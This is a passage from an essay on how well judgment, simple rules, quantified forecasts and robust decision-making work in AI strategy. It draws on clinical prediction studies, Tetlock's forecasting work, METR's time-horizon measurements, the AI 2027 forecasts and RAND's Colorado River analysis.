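A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, compared professionals' judgments with the results of formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to the difficulty of using weak cues rather than to inept professionals. People have trouble finding such cues and use them inconsistently, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts.

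In 1970, Lewis Goldberg isolated the effect of consistency. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from a personality test, then estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test. When he applied these weights to new patients, the resulting formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

Suppose a clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with the true diagnosis, and her actual judgments have a correlation of 0.8 with that usual way. If her departures from it are random, then

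accuracy of her judgments = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

A formula that follows her usual weights every time scores 0.5.

A formula that copies a person's usual weighting is attractive in AI strategy because building it doesn't require knowing any outcomes. A grantmaker could work out how she has weighed different considerations in past applications and apply the same weights to new ones. But if she has misjudged the direction of an important consideration, so that her usual weighting has a correlation of −0.5 with the truth, applying it consistently makes her judgments worse, moving their correlation with the truth from −0.4 to −0.5. She needs outcomes to find out whether consistency helps or hurts.

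### When experience misleads

Plenty of experience can still leave people worse off than ignorance. The engineer Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a 2015 paper by Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer that distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. A learning environment is "kind" if the two match closely and "wicked" if they don't. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Hogarth has also drawn the distinction in terms of feedback. His example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who forecasts rain and knows by the next day whether it rained.

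Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment is the ward of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Each new case made him more confident in his intuition, and more practice would only have made things worse.

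An AI company could learn a false lesson in a less dramatic way. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each new model it releases has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that 20 releases pass without one is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

So the company will probably see a perfect record and may conclude that its precautions are good enough. If later models are more capable, the record is also unrepresentative of the releases the company will apply that conclusion to.

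### Political experts and simple statistical rules

Kahneman and Klein cite long-range political forecasting as an environment with almost no usable cues. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and scored them years later. The experts typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. They were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, and on average they scored about as well as if they had given every outcome the same probability.

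An expert can know something and still score this badly. One common measure adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third always scores 0.67. Someone who gives 80% to the outcome she thinks most likely and 10% to each of the others scores 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong. If she is right half the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing, she averages 0.76, which is worse than if she had given all three outcomes equal probabilities.

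Tetlock scored simple statistical rules on the same questions. Some rules predicted that each outcome would occur as often as it had in the past, and others predicted that the latest trend would continue. He found no field in which experts clearly beat the trend rules, and formal statistical models did even better.

Trend rules couldn't have outperformed experts if the questions had contained no regularities at all, which complicates Kahneman and Klein's verdict that the task is "simply impossible". The experts seem to have done badly partly because their forecasts departed too readily from weak regularities. The verdict does seem right about great turning points. Kahneman and Klein point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls, and that nobody could have said how.

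Tetlock found that experts who explained events through one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many, particularly over the long range. A simple rule, such as projecting the past trend forward, would have helped them more because it keeps a forecaster close to the record, whereas a big idea gives her reasons to depart from it. Someone who reasons about every AI question from a single principle, such as "competition always defeats caution", is like Tetlock's weaker experts, even though the principle is simple.

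The trend rules also needed historical data. Such data goes back decades for economic growth, but there is no similar series on whether AI companies keep their safety promises when a rival pulls ahead.

### The rules that companies learn

Companies can't run hundreds of trials, but some still make rules from a handful of cases. In *Rational Heuristics*, Bingham and Eisenhardt (2011) studied six young technology companies from Singapore, the United States and Finland as they entered foreign markets. They used about 50 interviews to reconstruct what each company had done in each country. They counted a lesson as learned only if at least two people described it independently, and they checked whether the company had used it in later countries.

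All six companies began with rules about which opportunities to pursue and how to pursue them. A Singaporean security company had sold to computer managers at home. In Hong Kong, it found that auditors now controlled the budget, so it made a rule of selling to auditors. Rules about order and priority came later, because they require comparing several cases. Another Singaporean company found that Japanese customers wouldn't buy from it without American references, so it decided to enter the United States first, then Japan, then the rest of Asia.

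The companies also dropped rules. An American company had a rule of entering only English-speaking countries, which suited its founder, who had grown up in Britain. The rule helped in Australia and Britain but would have kept the company out of France, Germany and South Korea, so the executives dropped it without replacing it. A Finnish company stopped requiring itself to buy a local business in each country it entered, then rented an office in Britain and found partners in the United States. Bingham says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The power of simpler strategy* that executives have to work out which guidelines hold "across a lot of dissimilar experiences" and keep only those.

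Bingham and Eisenhardt argue that detailed analysis suits decisions with many similar precedents, and that simple rules suit strategy, where cases are few, varied and unpredictable. But people learn poorly from such cases, so a simple rule can be better than an elaborate analysis of one case and still be wrong. Another Finnish company succeeded in Sweden by having a young, inexperienced and cheap employee telephone customers. It made this a rule for new countries, then abandoned the rule because it wanted more experienced people in charge.

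The study gives only weak evidence that the rules improved results. Bingham and Eisenhardt chose these six companies from a group of 12 because the six had clearly learned explicit lessons, and they left the effects on performance to other papers. The companies also had a kind of feedback that is rare in AI strategy. The security company, for example, could see within a reasonable time that computer managers in Hong Kong weren't buying.

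### How much to fix in advance

Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009), in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*, used a computer simulation to ask how much a company's rules should specify. Each business opportunity has ten features, each either 0 or 1. A rule fixes some of the company's ten actions and leaves the others open, and the company improvises those by guessing. It captures the opportunity if enough actions match the features. In this example, the rule fixes five actions:

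| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | open | 1 | open | 1 | 0 | open | open | open | 0 |
| Actions taken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Seven actions match, so the company succeeds if the opportunity requires six matches. Improvising takes more attention than following a rule, and attention is limited, so a company that improvises every action can attempt fewer opportunities. A company that fixes every action by rule works fast but can capture a narrower range of opportunities.

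In the basic experiment, rules that fixed three of the ten actions did best. Fixing too few was worse than fixing too many. Davis and colleagues illustrate this with the formula ln(x)/x for performance, where x is the number of fixed actions. Performance peaks when x is about 2.7, is zero when x is 1, and is still 63% of its peak when x is 10. They chose the formula partly because it matched the simulation, so it isn't separate evidence.

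They then varied the market. Faster, more complicated or more ambiguous opportunities changed how well companies did, but not the best number of fixed actions. Only unpredictability lowered it. In the more predictable market, features took one value 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rules had the same mix. The chance that a fixed action was right was therefore

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

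compared with 50% for a guess. In the most unpredictable market, a fixed action was also right only 50% of the time, so all it did was save attention. A wide range of rules worked about equally well in the predictable market. In the unpredictable one, performance fell off sharply on both sides of the best number.

This supports having a few rules that leave much open when the future is hard to predict. It also suggests that new organizations should add rules quickly, since they usually start with too few. But the simulation assumes that the company has already learned its rules and that each one fits at least some opportunities. A failed attempt uses up only time and attention, and no single mistake can destroy the company or anyone outside it. The model therefore has little bearing on whether to exclude an action that might be catastrophic.

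### Grading decisions in AI strategy

Decisions in AI strategy differ widely in how much anyone can learn from them. Nobody has measured this, so the grades in the table are judgments. The grades concern the result people ultimately care about, which is often much harder to see than the first response to a decision.

| Decision | Speed of outcomes | Clarity | Number | Stability of the setting | Grade |
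|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Months to a few years | Moderate, for people hired | Dozens | Fairly stable | Fair |
| Public communication | Days for attention, years for influence | Good for attention, poor for influence | Many | Moderate | Fair for attention, poor for influence |
| Research agenda | Weeks for experiments, years for agendas | Good for experiments, poor for agendas | Many experiments, few agendas | Changes with each generation of models | Good for experiments, poor for agendas |
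| Policy position | Years | Poor | A handful | Unstable | Poor |
| Preventing catastrophe | Possibly never | Very poor | None | Unstable | Very poor |

Hiring gets the best overall grade, but personnel selectors are on Shanteau's list of professionals who perform poorly. An employer sees only how the people it hires perform. Suppose it interviews 100 candidates and hires 20, and 16 of them do well. It may take this 80% success rate as evidence that its interviews work. But if 64 of the 80 people it rejected would also have done well, the interviews added nothing, and the employer will never find out. It could learn more by scoring every candidate on a work sample before the interview and later checking whether the work sample or the interview better predicted performance. In the review of 136 studies, formulas predicted job turnover much better than professionals did, so a fixed scoring procedure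 is probably worth trying.

A campaigner who has published a hundred articles may be skilled at getting people to read about AI risk, but she gets no comparable feedback on whether their attention makes a catastrophe less likely. She may mistakenly extend her confidence about attracting readers to her judgments about reducing the risk, as a financial analyst who understands a company's business might assume he can also tell whether its stock is underpriced.

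Researchers soon find out whether a method makes today's models behave better in a test, and with practice they may develop good instincts about which experiments will work. But they have no experience of whether their whole agenda will help with much more capable systems. Their instincts may carry over to the next generation of models, but each change in how companies build models is a reason to check again.

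Someone who supports a licensing law can learn within a few years whether legislators pass it. The law's effect on safety takes longer to appear, and no one can observe the same country over the same period without the law. Other countries may offer comparisons, but they differ in many other ways. Advocates can therefore become skilled at getting laws passed and may mistake this for skill at choosing which laws to support.

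When no catastrophe follows an action meant to prevent one, the outcome doesn't show whether the action worked or there was never any danger. A near miss can reveal a weakness, but not how often the same precaution would work. Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, which doesn't depend on observed outcomes. A team describes its plan, imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and spends two minutes writing down why. This can uncover objections that people have kept to themselves, though it can't show which are correct.

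### What honesty can borrow from the past

Rules against lying and breaking promises seem to escape these limits because, as Mill argued, people have observed the results for thousands of years. But long experience alone is not enough. Physicians bled their patients for about two thousand years. Many patients recovered anyway, and the physicians credited the bleeding. If experience supports honesty, it must be because people get better feedback on dishonesty than physicians got on bleeding.

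Liars get rather poor feedback. A liar sees at once that the lie got him out of trouble, but the damage comes later, if someone finds out, and he may never hear of the job or favor he lost. An honest person suffers the drawbacks of honesty immediately and seldom notices the benefits. Either of them could easily learn from their own experience that lying works.

People also learn from being lied to, which is a much kinder learning environment. Almost everybody has discovered lies and broken promises, often within days or weeks, and knows whether they trusted the person afterwards. They can also compare notes with others who dealt with the same person, so a community's combined experience includes damage that the liar doesn't notice. That experience still leaves out undiscovered lies, so it is much better evidence of how discovery affects trust than of how often lies are discovered.

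The next test, Hogarth's, is whether the setting where people learned the rule matches the one where they would use it. An AI company that promises regulators to report dangerous test results is in a familiar position, because it will deal with them again and they can sometimes check and will remember. The match is much worse for someone who thinks one lie could prevent human extinction. Past experience can tell her what a discovered lie would do to her credibility, but there is no record of lies that prevented extinction to help her judge whether hers would work. A long history of promise-keeping also doesn't show which promises a company should make about a technology it doesn't yet understand.

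A rule against ever working at a frontier AI company has been tested by only a few years of experience, but some of the beliefs it rests on are older than AI. One is that people who join an organization to change it usually end up changing themselves or being ignored. Other fields offer evidence on this, including the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. Some scientists who stayed tried the next year to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japanese cities without warning, and failed. This is one dramatic case, and people are less likely to hear about insiders who quietly changed a dangerous plan, so a fair test would have to count both successes and failures.

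The rule also depends on the belief that the employee's work would speed up frontier AI. The company can measure part of this within months, such as how much a new training method reduces costs, but it can't easily tell how soon someone else would have found the same method. Another belief behind the rule is that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody has observed an outcome that could settle whether it does, and the history of other industries or another decade of work at AI companies might not supply one. For jobs that would clearly speed up AI, the researcher's rule therefore depends mostly on an argument about the effects of speed, which a rule against lying to her colleagues does not need.

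## How quantified forecasts of AI have fared

An AI strategist who decides by calculation nearly always needs a forecast of how fast AI will improve. For example, a research program that takes five years to produce useful results may be worth little if the most dangerous systems arrive in three. The target dates of some numerical forecasts of AI progress have now passed, so this is one of the few parts of AI strategy where calculations can be checked against outcomes.

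### What a time horizon measures

Many of these forecasts start from a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and looked at how the models' success rates fell as the tasks got longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

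chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The model therefore has an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person a little over an hour.

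The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish them much faster than people do. The tasks are self-contained and have clear tests of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which an employee who knows the project might do much faster. In a list of cautions that METR (2026) published, one of the original paper's main authors adds that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work a company can automate, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

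### One trend, several forecasts

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated how quickly the leading models' horizons were doubling. The answer depended on how far back the data went. A horizon of h grows in d days to

h × 2^(d / doubling time)

With Opus 4.6's 12 hours as the starting point, the three estimates give very different horizons a year later.

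| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours |

Forty-four hours is a little over a working week, and 206 hours is more than a working month. Both forecasts extend a steady trend and differ only in the starting point chosen for it. Forecasting flu involves a similar choice. The recent data are the better guide if something changed in 2024, but otherwise they are only a smaller and noisier sample.

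The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The low end with the slow trend gives 18 hours after a year, and the high end with the fast trend gives more than 1,100.

One year of results allows a rough test. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, though according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months would give 3.3 hours a year later, while doubling every three to five months would give between 5 and 16. Opus 4.6, released a year later, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which is within the range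 for the faster trend.

The faster trend predicted better, but a careful forecaster in early 2025 had good reason to prefer the longer series. The faster trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies devote a sizable share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

### How good the measurements are

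Some of METR's figures change a good deal with the method of analysis. In a check on its own methods published in March 2026, METR (2026) found that counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimate for long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to about 7 hours.

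The task lengths are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest have probably been overestimated, because an estimate that is too high is more likely to be among the highest. The best-looking option in a comparison is usually overestimated for the same reason.

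These errors do little to weaken the claim that horizons have grown enormously. GPT-4's horizon is under 4 minutes on the newer tasks, and no plausible correction would reduce 12 hours to that. The errors matter more for the growth rate, because the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when the old tasks were replaced with the new ones.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may not reflect the same gain in capability at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress through this easier range may explain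 part of the apparent acceleration after GPT-4, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve, which is above that range.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so they could not settle which of the year-ahead forecasts in the table was right. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) presented new evaluations of models' ability to help with AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

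AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these two pairs of figures, using each range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives rough horizons for OpenAI's own work.

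| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The horizon appears to be doubling about every five months at a 50% success rate, but to be improving very little at 80%. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

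In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, whereas an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work. That explanation is plausible, and it means that strategists shouldn't use METR's chart alone to predict when AI will automate research.

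### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and then rapidly takes over AI research. They backed it with a detailed model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One version of the model built on METR's horizons:

1. Take the leading model's current horizon.
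2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
3. Count the doublings between the two, and estimate how long they will take.
4. Shorten the result to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

The model repeated this many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produced a range of dates. In many of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

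T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months. The table shows how this affects a forecast for reaching a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 65 months | 37 months |
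| 1 second | 23 | 115 months | 46 months |

Starting from a horizon about a thousand times shorter delays the result by 50 months under steady doubling, but by less than 9 months when the doublings speed up. The measured horizon, the model's main link to data, therefore had little influence on the accelerating runs, and the assumed 10% speed-up largely determined the date. titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). titotal also objected that other curves fit the past data about as well and led to very different futures.

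Lifland and his colleagues accepted several of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but still defended accelerating growth. The idea is reasonable, because an AI that could do any task a person can would have no limit on its horizon. To reach that point, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some stage. The METR author who listed the cautions accepts this argument but warns that there is little data on how much faster growth will be. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, changing only the setting for this acceleration can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

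In the newer model, an automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for such an AI from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had moved their dates later during 2025.

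Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's new tasks showed faster growth and new models had kept to the fast trend. He also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because one model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That second change removes about 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or roughly half a year at his new rate.

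If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's level of a little over an hour, it would reach one working year around September 2029. Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier, mainly because he expects progress to speed up. He may be right, but much less data supports that expectation than supports the rest of his forecast.

### Forecasts that have come due

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI automates coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen about 35 months after publication, in March 2028.

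The authors graded their own predictions, which most forecasters don't do, and reported an unflattering result. But they chose the grading method, and the predictions for 2025 were the easiest part of the scenario because they covered the period before its famous rapid acceleration. Other comparisons have produced quite different results.

| What is compared with *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|
| Predictions for 2025, graded by the authors | About 65% of the predicted pace |
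| Speed-up of AI development at Anthropic by autumn 2026 | Several months ahead of the scenario, according to the blogger Zvi |
| Length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Less than a hundredth of the scenario's figure, according to Naam |

The verdict in the middle row comes from Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on an investigation METR published in November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

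This surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. It is less clear how far off these expectations were. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's broader estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that before publication Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved fastest.

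Larger panels have erred in the same direction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' median was 8.6% and the superforecasters' was 2.3%, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

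Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one medal doesn't prove that the panels were badly wrong, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. The superforecasters' caution would usually have made their forecasts more accurate, for the same reasons that Tetlock's trend rules beat his experts. Here it probably made them less accurate, because they relied on a period of slow progress just before progress sped up.

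Forecasts can also be much too early. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 but did not define it precisely enough to score the prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* supplied a stricter definition and put the chance at about 6%. Agents still fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests the doubts were justified.

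Changes in a forecast are weaker evidence than results. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier during part of the same period. These changes are compatible because the forecasts concern different events. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a set of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, so its date depends partly on when someone runs all of those tests on one system. The date for the automated coder depends on what AI can do for a software company.

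Whether simple extrapolation has beaten detailed models depends on which trend is extrapolated. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about 3.6 times in a year. A doubling time of seven months predicted 1.7 doublings, less than half of what happened. *AI 2027* predicted progress about 1.5 times faster than what happened, by its authors' own grading, which is a smaller error in the other direction. A doubling time of three to five months predicted between 2.4 and 4 doublings and was the most accurate. These scores don't measure quite the same thing, and they cover roughly one year.

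The tests of investment rules used hundreds of months of returns, and their results could still be disputed. One year of AI progress is too little data to rank the methods. It gives some support for following recent data closely, but little for adding model components that can't be checked against data, since most of the detailed model's measured information came from the same trend the simple model used.

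### From dates to decisions

Even a crude date can help someone choose between plans that take different amounts of time. Suppose a funder in November 2026 can pay for a project that will be useful within months, or for a program that will train safety researchers for three years. The training program is worth twice as much if its graduates start work before AI companies automate coding, and nothing if they don't. If q is the chance that automation comes first, the program is the better choice when

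2 × (1 − q) > 1

which means q must be below 50%. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 puts q above 50%, so he should fund the quick project. Lifland's median of mid-2030 puts it below 50%, so he should fund the training program. They work together and use the same model, yet their forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

A better record of predicting dates would help settle that disagreement, but it would not show whether the program is worth twice as much as the project or whether its graduates would make AI safer. The funder has to estimate both, and those estimates have no record of accuracy.

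Dates are even less help to the researcher who has to decide whether to take the job in training efficiency. She needs an estimate of

P(catastrophe if she takes the job) − P(catastrophe if she declines)

Even a perfect record of predicting when AI will reach particular capabilities would not show whether speeding up AI has a positive or negative effect. For example, both sides of the dispute over whether it does harm could accept a correct forecast that AI will automate coding in June 2029.

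Forecasters could try to predict the effects of actions directly. They might estimate the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if Congress passes a licensing law, and again if it doesn't. But Congress will either pass the law or not, so only one of the estimates can be scored. The difference between them also may not reflect the law's effect. Congress is more likely to pass such a law after a series of alarming failures, so forecasters could reasonably expect more accidents if the law passes, even if they think it would prevent some.

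Smaller questions avoid part of this problem. If some AI companies let outsiders test a model before release and others don't, forecasters can predict how often each group's models will cause serious incidents, and both predictions can be scored. The two groups would still differ in other ways, and with so few companies at the frontier, it would take many releases to build a useful record.

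## Simulations of policies across many futures

Some policy analysts use computers to simulate a proposed policy in thousands of possible futures to find out where it fails and how to improve it. They do this without deciding which future is most likely.

The approach grew partly out of a 1982 argument at RAND, an American research organization. RAND's analysts had already built detailed computer simulations of combat when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and a British fleet set out to retake them. Colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modelers to predict the war. Everyone knew what forces each side had, and the fleet's two-month voyage left plenty of time, but the modelers declined, explaining that their models were meant to provide insight. The skeptics wondered how anyone could trust those insights if the models' predictions were unreliable.

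Robust decision-making (RDM), which RAND researchers developed around the turn of the century, is an attempt to answer them. Lempert, who helped create the method, says in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

### How RDM works

An RDM study usually has five steps:

1. Analysts and the people affected list the options, the uncertain factors and the measures of success, and choose a computer model that connects them.
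2. The analysts run each option in many futures. A "future" is one combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. They look for what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. They compare the options' strengths and weaknesses in those conditions.
5. They revise the options to repair the weaknesses, add new futures that might break the revised versions, and run everything again.

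In the third step, a search program looks for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the program finds that 150 futures combine high demand with a long drought. If the policy fails in 120 of those 150, the description covers 60% of the failures, and 80% of the futures it fits are failures. A longer description might do better on both figures but would be harder to use.

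In ordinary decision analysis, people first agree on probabilities and then work out the best option. Robust decision making (RDM) starts from the options, so people who disagree about the future can still take part by checking how each policy does in the futures they expect.

### A plan for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began studying whether the river could meet the states' needs over the next 50 years. RAND helped them apply RDM. They combined many projections of the river's flow with six scenarios for demand and two for dam operations, which gave 23,508 futures. For each future, a computer model simulated the river and its 12 main reservoirs month by month from 2012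 to 2060.

One measure of success was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed at least 1,000 feet above sea level. Under existing management, it fell below that level in many futures. These failures were concentrated in futures where the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot of water covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record contained similar conditions, so planners had reason to take them seriously without agreeing on a climate forecast.

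The study then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. The simulated managers added measures only when reservoirs or streamflow fell below set levels. In futures with declining supply, the package with every measure and the package chosen for reliability left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, at a cost of about $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package chosen for its environmental effects cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

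In a follow-up analysis, Bloom (2015) compared these flexible plans with two fixed ones: changing nothing, which did worst in dry futures, and building everything, which did worst in wet ones. Plans that added measures as conditions worsened did reasonably well in both, though some still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. He also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was around 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets.

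The states and the bureau went on to develop measures that the study had identified as low-regret. That is a practical achievement, since the seven states compete for the same water. It doesn't show that RDM led to better decisions than conventional planning, because nobody can observe how the region would have fared under a conventional plan. Mogensen and Thorstad point out in *Tough enough?* (2022) that the long-run effects of such decisions are not yet visible, and that existing evaluations of RDM mostly study how people use and perceive its tools.

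### Slow, medium and fast AI progress

An invented example shows how the choice of method can change the decision. Suppose a government is considering three AI policies. Under policy A, it waits for harm to appear before regulating. Under policy B, it requires testing and builds up its ability to inspect AI companies. Under policy C, it imposes strict controls now. The table gives each policy's payoff if AI progress is slow, medium or fast.

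| Policy | Slow | Medium | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 100 | 20 | −60 | 130 |
| B: test and inspect | 60 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| C: strict controls | 10 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

Someone who gives slow, medium and fast progress probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets these expected values:

A: 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × (−60) = 68

B: 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 54

C: 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 22

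She should choose A. A colleague who reverses the probabilities gets −28, 30 and 58, and should choose C.

*Regret* is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. If progress is fast, C scores highest at 70 and A scores −60, so A's regret is 130. B has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, 50, so someone who wants to limit regret would choose B. *Robust satisficing* means choosing the option that stays good enough across the widest range of futures. It also favors B, the only policy that scores at least 15 in every future.

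The two colleagues can also calculate how much their probabilities could differ before they favor different policies. If both accept a 20% chance of medium progress, A has the highest expected value when the chance of fast progress is below about 22%, B when it is between 22% and 42%, and C when it is higher. People who put the chance of fast progress at 25% and 40% could therefore both support B despite disagreeing about the forecast.

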